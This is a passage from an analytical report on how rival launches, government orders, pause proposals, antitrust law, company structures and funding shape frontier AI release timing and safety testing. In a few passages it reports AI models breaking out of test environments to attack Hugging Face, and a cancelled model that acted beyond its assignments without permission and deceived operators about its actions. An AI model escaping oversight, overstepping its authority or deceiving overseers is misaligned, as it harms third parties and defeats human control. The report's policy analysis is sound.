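The evidence that rivals influenced the release date is much weaker. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it was trying to announce before Google did. But staff attributed the date to OpenAI's leaders without explaining why they chose it. Jan Leike, who resigned as head of a safety team days after the launch, complained that safety had lost out to "shiny" products but did not blame a competitor.

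### DeepSeek R1 and the testing reports of April 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models on some tests. About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X by praising R1 and writing that his company would "pull up some releases", or launch them earlier than planned.

Launches that competition moved are harder to identify. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 11 days after R1 came out, but Altman had said in December that the company planned to launch it around the end of January. R1 is very unlikely to have moved that date by more than a few days, and there is no sign that it shortened the model's testing.

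On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced its testing times. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had recently given testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the same investigation.

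The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline in testing time. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, and a developer can reuse some earlier results when testing an update. Automated tests can also cover in a night what used to take people weeks. A few months later, METR had three weeks of access to GPT-5 before its launch, so testing time did not fall to a few days for every model. But the eight sources also described fewer resources and less thorough work, which better software would not explain.

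OpenAI referred the newsletter Obsolete to its newly updated Preparedness Framework when asked about the report, and defended its safety practices.

News outlets disagreed about which competitors were responsible for OpenAI's shortened testing. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasised open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. Both explanations are plausible as background, but neither outlet cites a message or meeting in which OpenAI cut a test because of a rival.

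### The "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 is the clearest case of a competitor's launch changing a company's priorities. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's best model on many tests. On December 1, Sam Altman sent staff a "code red" memo calling for a surge of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days later.

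| Event | Date | Days since the previous OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| Code red memo | December 1, 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |

Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* reports that, according to The Verge's sources, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December and then moved the date forward. Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* gives the new target as December 9.

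OpenAI disputed this account. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had built it before the memo. Executives also said they had worked on the model for many months and that it would be wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

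A company can spend months developing a model, plan to launch it just before the new year, and then bring the launch forward because a rival does well. Simo's remark about the week of the launch directly contradicts The Verge's sources, and only OpenAI's internal schedule could show which account is right. The memo alone would not be enough, because OpenAI had declared code reds before. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described them as a way to focus staff on one goal.

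There is little evidence that safety testing of GPT-5.2 suffered. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* reports that some employees asked for a delay, but that they wanted the time to improve the model. Hall cites The Verge, whose sources said the model was ready for release. Simo said OpenAI only releases models when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. If testing had already finished, launching earlier only shortened the wait before release.

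In response to competition, Altman told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. A developer with limited staff and chips may respond to a rival by launching one product sooner and several others later.

The episode also links competition to the need to pay for computing power. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Altman feared that, if ChatGPT fell out of favour, OpenAI might be unable to pay for the $1.4 trillion worth of deals it had signed.

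### OpenAI's test monitoring in 2026

According to a New York Times investigation, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while it tested them. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. The Times reporters saw the messages, and Business Standard reprinted the investigation as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

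Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. The harm came from testing rather than from customers' use of a released model. A developer under pressure to launch can create danger before the launch by testing too little or by running powerful models without enough supervision.

The emails do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. It is unclear whether deadlines contributed to them. OpenAI has said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

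In their reply, the executives mention a schedule but no competitor. 凤凰网 quotes Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, who thinks OpenAI has focused more on beating competitors than on protecting its own systems. He may be right, but he is judging the company from outside.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, the most serious level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3, 27 days after the announcement. Paying customers were to get it within days, but OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers,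 as Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The 27-day interval could be evidence of haste or restraint, because the planned launch date isn't known. It seems short for such a serious finding, but OpenAI may have started on the safeguards long before, and it may have originally planned to launch in August.

### Launches postponed despite competition

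OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after launching its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The model was due in October, and OpenAI had intended it for both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions closely enough and took actions beyond its assignments without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had done (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026).

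The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company could have announced the model. OpenAI faced intense competition and was losing billions of dollars a quarter, so the case is good evidence that test results can still stop a launch.

OpenAI gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than it might appear, losing only the difference between that model and those it was already selling. Customers had only just received GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had launched two more GPT-6 models the week before. After the attack on Hugging Face, releasing a model that deceived its operators would also have been unusually risky for the company's reputation. A developer whose only competitive model failed the same tests would face a harder decision.

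OpenAI also postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to allow more safety tests, and released it in August. Extra testing matters more for such a model because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Anthropic likewise chose to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026, whereas the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 that June.

Developers have good reason to publicise decisions that show restraint. The account of GPT-6.1 Astra came partly from an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, whereas the accounts of hurried tests came mostly from anonymous staff and leaked messages. The public record may therefore cover restraint more completely than haste.

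### Safety policies that allow for a rival's behaviour

Some developers have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025 covers it in a section on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists, as the contents page of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* shows. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company explains in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Before doing so, it promises to

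- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Whether relaxing safeguards adds much risk depends on which models attackers use. Suppose that OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and an equally capable rival model stops 80%. If 1,000 attackers split evenly between the two and each makes one request, 105 succeed. If OpenAI then relaxes its filters to 85%, 175 succeed. But if all 1,000 would use the rival's model anyway, 200 succeed whatever OpenAI does. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore good only if attackers readily switch to the weakest model.

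The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of a careless rival's, but OpenAI could still lower them almost that far. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would largely set the standard for the rest. The main protection against this is the requirement that each company show that overall risk has not risen, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards makes that judgment itself.

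Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar but broader clause. It let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's general promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, partly because pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued. It still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

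Anthropic's revised policy gives a company more freedom when it is behind, or thinks it is, than when it is ahead. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a firm gains little safety by slowing down when its rival is level with it. But two close competitors could each believe the other is ahead, and then neither would have to wait.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the least specific of the three. It said Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition is not tied to any particular release, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when Google was relying on it.

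OpenAI's clause does not explain the cases of hurried testing. The GPT-4o tests and the Financial Times report both predate it, and executives cited the schedule to justify the speed of the 2026 tests. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The clause also governs only how strong the safeguards must be, so a company can meet every formal requirement and still give its testers one week instead of four without publicly acknowledging it.

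### How far the cases establish cause

These cases show that launch dates have sometimes overridden safety concerns at two leading developers, but not how often this happens. Journalists usually learn of a hurried launch from an unhappy employee, and employees have little reason to contact a journalist when testing goes normally. Five reported cases could mean that there were five hurried launches and all of them leaked, or that there were 50 and one in ten leaked.

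OpenAI accounts for five of the six cases in the table. It may hurry more than its competitors, which would fit its larger losses. Journalists may also find out more about OpenAI because it has the best-known product and many former employees willing to criticise it.

A company might also insist on a release date for reasons other than competition, such as bringing in revenue, impressing investors or stopping engineers from polishing a product indefinitely. Attributing shorter testing to competition requires knowing what the company would have done if its competitor had launched later.

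Surprise launches by rivals offer the best chance of finding out whether competition moves release dates or shortens testing. DeepSeek chose R1's release date without regard to how OpenAI's tests were going, so any sudden change in OpenAI's plans that week was probably related to R1. Researchers could compare planned and actual launch dates, as in the test for fundraising effects, and also count testing days. Dates should move most for developers with a nearly finished model and barely at all for those with nothing ready. If dates moved but the number of testing days stayed the same, competition would be hurrying launches without making them less safe.

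Developers already have the launch calendars and test logs needed to check whether competition moved release dates or shortened testing. An outside auditor could examine these records without publishing anything about unreleased models. Without such an audit, Altman's post about R1 and the disputed date of GPT-5.2 are the closest to direct evidence that a rival's launch leads other developers to release sooner, and neither includes evidence that a safety test was shortened.

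## Rules, agreements and company structures meant to slow releases

A developer that delays a model on its own loses business to rivals that don't, but a delay that binds all developers costs each one less. Suppose a new model raises its developer's revenue by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%. A developer that waits while its rival launches gives up 10%. If both wait, each gives up 4%, because it also avoids the 6% loss from the other's launch. At Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $3.85 billion a month, a month's delay would cost it $0.39 billion if it waited alone and $0.15 billion if its rival waited too.

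When two developers agree to delay their releases, neither loses customers to the other's new model while they wait. This matters more when lost customers are hard to win back. But if a third developer stays outside the agreement and launches, the two that are waiting lose customers to it.

To slow competitors, an arrangement must bind them and let each check that the others are complying. Its effect also depends on whether it limits release or development.

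| Arrangement | Does it bind rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes, if the leading developers join | Not yet | Development |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | No | Nothing to check yet | Neither |
| Government access before release | Only those that take part | No, the terms are secret | Release, if reviews take extra time |
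| Export-control order, June 2026 | No, Anthropic only | Yes | Release |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | No, OpenAI only | Partly | Release |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Partly, through auditors | Neither |
| Ownership structures | No | Very little | Whatever the directors decide |

### Proposals for a joint slowdown

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post that some critics dismissed as marketing, describes what a joint slowdown would require. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

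Verifying compliance is the hardest part. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. It cites a nuclear arms treaty as evidence that rivals can check on each other, but says such systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the plan "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can also break down if a firm can race for long enough before its rival notices.

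The proposal covers development, so developers could keep launching models they had already trained. They might spend more time testing these models, because no rival could overtake them with something newer. But they would still compete for the same customers, and a company would still lose sales by holding back a finished model.

On July 28, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they want to prepare for a slowdown, not start one now. That helps explain why so many senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

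Support varied by company. A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. He also notes that xAI, which is part of SpaceX, is conspicuously absent. An agreement without xAI would leave the companies that joined exposed to a well-funded competitor.

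Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

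*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on AI companies to set up a pacing agreement immediately, without waiting for Washington, and to have third parties verify it. The five lawmakers sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, but their statement has no legal force.

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI unilaterally paused parts of its frontier-model development, at least briefly. It still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after disclosing the attack. A pause in development does not necessarily delay the next launch if the model is far enough along.

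#### Whether a pause would serve the leaders

A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), gives the simplest reason for suspicion, which is that Anthropic would benefit if competitors stopped developing while its own billions in revenue kept coming in. A pause would help whichever company had the best products when the pause began. Companies that were behind would lose their chance to overtake it, and new ones might never get started.

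This objection is stronger for a short pause than for a long one. If a pause held Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level, sales alone would not cover the compute payments due from late 2027. The company would need to win many more customers with its existing models, which is possible but uncertain.

If a company promises to pause only when everyone else does, it gives up little until the others agree. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will not slow development alone but will let outside evaluators work inside it. Accepting those evaluators is better evidence of good faith, because Anthropic takes on that burden whether or not its competitors follow.

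### The antitrust problem

AI companies that agreed to pause together might break US competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by giving a good reason. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

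Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

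| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Uncertain: easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Formal agreement | Developers commit to each other to pause | High |
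| Statute | The law requires a pause at set thresholds | Little, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for leaving would make a pause effective, but they also create the legal problem because they all help to prove that competitors made an agreement. The pacing framework that Bores and colleagues want would have several of these features.

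Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

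Federal regulators could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that the agencies could use new guidelines to explain when a safety pause would come under the rule of reason. An act of Congress would be a cleaner solution, though he considers it the least likely option in the near term. He also warns against a general exemption, since companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

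### Government delays in 2026

A government can delay competitors' models without any agreement between the companies. In 2026, the US government gained some influence over release dates, but mostly used it on one company at a time.

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A June 2 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

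Giving the government early access to a model delays its launch only if the government's review takes longer than the developer's other preparations. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before the model's launch. A 30-day government review that started on the same day would have delayed the launch by nine days, or not at all if the model had needed another month of work anyway.

The framework's terms are secret, so it is hard to judge whether it treats companies equally. A developer that cannot see them cannot know whether its rivals will have to wait as long as it does. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump in September to publish the framework.

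Even if every developer had to wait the same 30 days, some of the pressure would remain. The developer that submitted its model first would still launch first, so companies would hurry to submit. The wait would protect the time for testing after submission, but developers might cut the testing they do beforehand. They could also keep using the model internally while they waited.

#### The export-control order and GPT-5.6

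The clearest example of a government-imposed delay was the June export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, while Anthropic's competitors could keep selling theirs. This put Anthropic in a similar position to a company that delays a release when its competitors do not, although Anthropic had not chosen the delay.

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to postpone the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and the company released the model in stages instead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The two largest independent developers therefore both faced delays within a month, but on different terms. Mark Pincus, an investor in both, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build with "a moving target".

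Unpredictable delays could weaken the incentive to be first, because the company with the most capable model is the most likely to be stopped. They could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities or reporting them. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for AI companies, since investors may pay less for a developer if the government controls when it can sell its best products.

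Neither delay applied to developers in China. Axios mentions two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity, but Barry later estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models on cyber capabilities. A three-week delay would use up about a tenth of a lead that long.

#### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which is weaker than legally binding. Anthropic's Amodei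 called it only "a start".

The companies promised to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House later set deadlines, and Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

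These dates apply equally to all six signatories, so the Accord binds rivals better than the June orders did, though only by consent. But its published terms set no waiting period before a launch and no limit on development. An audit would delay a model only if the company chose to wait for the result or felt obliged to fix something the auditors found. The Accord could still make later agreements easier, because companies that had opened their records to auditors would have less to set up before they could verify a slowdown.

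### Company structures

A company's ownership can affect whether it delays a release when delay costs money, though it cannot bind the company's rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures meant to protect their missions from pressure for profit.

#### Public benefit status

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this structure lets a board pursue all three at once. If delaying a release for safety cost $390 million, the directors would therefore have a good legal answer to shareholders who complained.

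The status does not oblige directors to delay a release, and they could use the same duty to justify an early one, for example by arguing that a model would help medical researchers. Axios suggested before the listing that some investors might value the shares less because of the status. But investors who had already allowed for occasional delays would have less reason to sell when one happened.

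#### Anthropic's trust and founder vote

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share in Anthropic that lets its trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the five trustee seats are filled. The trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

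The seven founders jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

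Outside shareholders could not vote out managers who delayed a model, but a fall in the share price would still hurt the founders. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83. A 4% fall, like the one prediction markets implied in October, would cost each founder about $800 million. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so each would personally lose about $160 million.

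The trustees could delay a launch that the managers wanted by replacing directors until the board ordered them to wait. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body focused on good governance rather than AI safety, so the trustees might rely on the managers' account of the risks. The structure is therefore better at protecting managers who choose to delay a release than at preventing them from launching.

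#### OpenAI's foundation

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation, under a structure that OpenAI agreed to with state attorneys general in October 2025. The agreement let the foundation's safety committee keep the power to halt a model's release, so on paper the committee can delay a launch more directly than Anthropic's trustees can.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. By staying private, OpenAI avoids quarterly pressure from public shareholders, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

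#### Whether anyone has tested these structures

There is no public case of Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation forcing managers to delay a model they wanted to release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but as far as is known, the managers made both decisions themselves.

The closest test of these structures came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about a launch date, and OpenAI has since changed its structure, but it showed that employees can force a board to reverse a decision it has the legal right to make. Trustees who blocked a valuable launch would face a similar risk, because many employees own shares and a rival could hire them.

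## How the source of funding changes the urgency to release

A right to delay a launch is of little use to a company that would run out of money first. A developer's runway, or how long its cash will last, is

runway = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

A company that earns more than it spends has no runway to calculate, because its cash is growing. A unit of a larger company usually has no separate cash, so its runway depends on how much money the parent can afford to lose and how long the parent's managers will accept the losses.

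### A month's delay with and without a parent

Suppose a developer loses $1 billion a month and has a new model that would add $100 million a month in margin. It plans to raise $10 billion at a post-money valuation of $100 billion once the model is on sale. If it raised the money before then, investors would value the company at only $80 billion and would receive 12.5% of it instead of 10%, a difference worth $2.5 billion at the higher valuation.

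With $12 billion in cash, the developer can postpone both the launch and the fundraising by a month, which costs it $100 million. With only $1 billion, it would run out of money just as the model came out, so it would have to raise money before the launch, and the delay would cost $2.6 billion.

If the developer belongs to a profitable parent, the parent still loses the $100 million in sales, but it avoids the other $2.5 billion because the developer does not have to sell shares at a bad time. The launch may also help or hurt the parent's other businesses, and that effect can be larger than either figure.

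A parent company's money also cannot extend the time a model stays competitive, which is typically a few months according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026).

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the richest parent of any developer compared here. Alphabet, which owns Google, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But its capital spending, mostly on AI infrastructure, was $51.4 billion, and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was −$9.1 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares.

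Alphabet expects capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, which is $75 billion a quarter. The third-quarter figures imply that its operations brought in $42.3 billion. If that amount did not grow, capital spending would exceed it by about $33 billion a quarter in 2027, and the money from June would cover the shortfall for about eight months. This estimate is pessimistic, since Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year and Alphabet could build fewer data centers. Even so, Google's AI spending now depends partly on investors.

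Alphabet can meet large commitments more easily than Anthropic can. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's commitments at $1.08 trillion, some of it due after 2031. That is about two years of Alphabet's revenue at the third-quarter rate, while Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is about 13 years of its own revenue. The two totals may not count the same kinds of contract.

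The strongest pressure on Google is probably protecting its search business. Search brought in $63.4 billion, half of Alphabet's revenue, but its growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after the results, wiping out over $280 billion of market value. Investors were also worried about the negative cash flow, so slower search growth explains only part of the fall.

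An existing business can give a developer reason to delay a release or to hurry it, depending on the competition. Suppose Google's search business earns $20 billion a month, and a Google chatbot would earn $100 million a month but draw away 2% of search revenue, or $400 million. With no rival chatbot, Google would lose $300 million a month by releasing its own, so it should wait. Now suppose Google has the same search revenue, but a rival's chatbot would take 3% of it, or $600 million a month, unless Google offered one too. Releasing the chatbot would then reduce Google's monthly loss from $600 million to $300 million, so each month of delay would cost $300 million.

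Google fits this example, since it held back its chatbot in 2021 but launched Bard soon after ChatGPT appeared. The fear of losing search revenue may be exaggerated, though. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was increasing the number of searches, which grew at its fastest rate in five years. Revenue growth slowed at the same time, so each additional search may earn less.

Google also earns money when Anthropic, a competitor, makes sales. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists roughly $800 billion of compute commitments by Anthropic, including about $115 billion to Google Cloud and about $161 billion for leases of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom. If Anthropic took $100 million of sales from Google, spent about half of it on compute, as it did in the second quarter, and split that spending in proportion to its commitments, Google would get back about $7 million through Google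 Cloud. Even if Google also received all the money from the chip leases, the total would be only $17 million.

### Meta

Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, while operating income fell 37% from a year earlier to $13.0 billion. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) attributes much of the fall to an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states. If Meta counted the whole settlement in that quarter, its operating income would have been about $31 billion without it.

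AI is also putting pressure on Meta's cash. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the company's capital spending nearly doubled in a year. An AI-generated summary accompanying the article in The Straits Times mentions a plan to raise money by selling non-voting stock, which would keep Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in control.

Meta can make money from a model without selling it. Gertz and Kilcrease list better-targeted advertising as one way companies profit from using AI internally. If a new model raised Meta's revenue by 1% this way, Meta would gain about $215 million a month, even if it delayed the model's public release.

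Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so direct sales cannot have been its main reason for releasing them. It may have wanted to learn from outside developers, attract researchers or make it harder for competitors to charge high prices.

Meta began an expensive hiring campaign in mid-2025 and launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, in the third quarter of 2026. Meta could keep its customers for a year without a competitive model because they are mainly advertisers, while Anthropic would have struggled to keep its own. But Meta may not have chosen to wait, since its earlier models had disappointed and it was rebuilding its team.

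The main pressure on Meta is probably to show that its spending on chips and researchers is producing results. Zuckerberg opened his comments on the quarter with the new models and added that "our investments are paying off". This is weak evidence, since almost any chief executive would mention a major launch in an earnings announcement.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Gertz and Kilcrease quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2019 that the company had "no current plans to make revenue" and would ask a future AI how to earn a return for investors. Now OpenAI has to cover very large losses. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is using about $3.75 billion a month. If it has received all of that money, about $92 billion would have been left at the end of November, enough for roughly two more years. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out cash OpenAI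 already had, or lower, because investors often pay for such large rounds in instalments.

At its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, Anthropic's $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit would last more than 60 years. This result is unrealistic because the runway formula uses present spending, and Anthropic has already agreed to spend far more. The earlier estimate is more useful: if revenue stalled, the money would last about three years, counting from late 2027.

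OpenAI's main pressure is probably to bring in enough sales and investment to cover its losses. Altman reportedly worried about this during the "code red" of December 2025. Anthropic has more time and mainly needs to grow enough to use the computing power it has ordered. It launches new models every few weeks or months, but it withheld Mythos Preview while it was short of chips.

The kind of customer may also affect the urgency to release. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to be more cautious about AI risks than consumers are. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, while OpenAI depends more on consumers. If cautious customers leave after a serious failure, Anthropic has a stronger commercial reason than OpenAI to test carefully. But businesses also switch to better models, so they can increase the pressure to release.

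### xAI inside SpaceX

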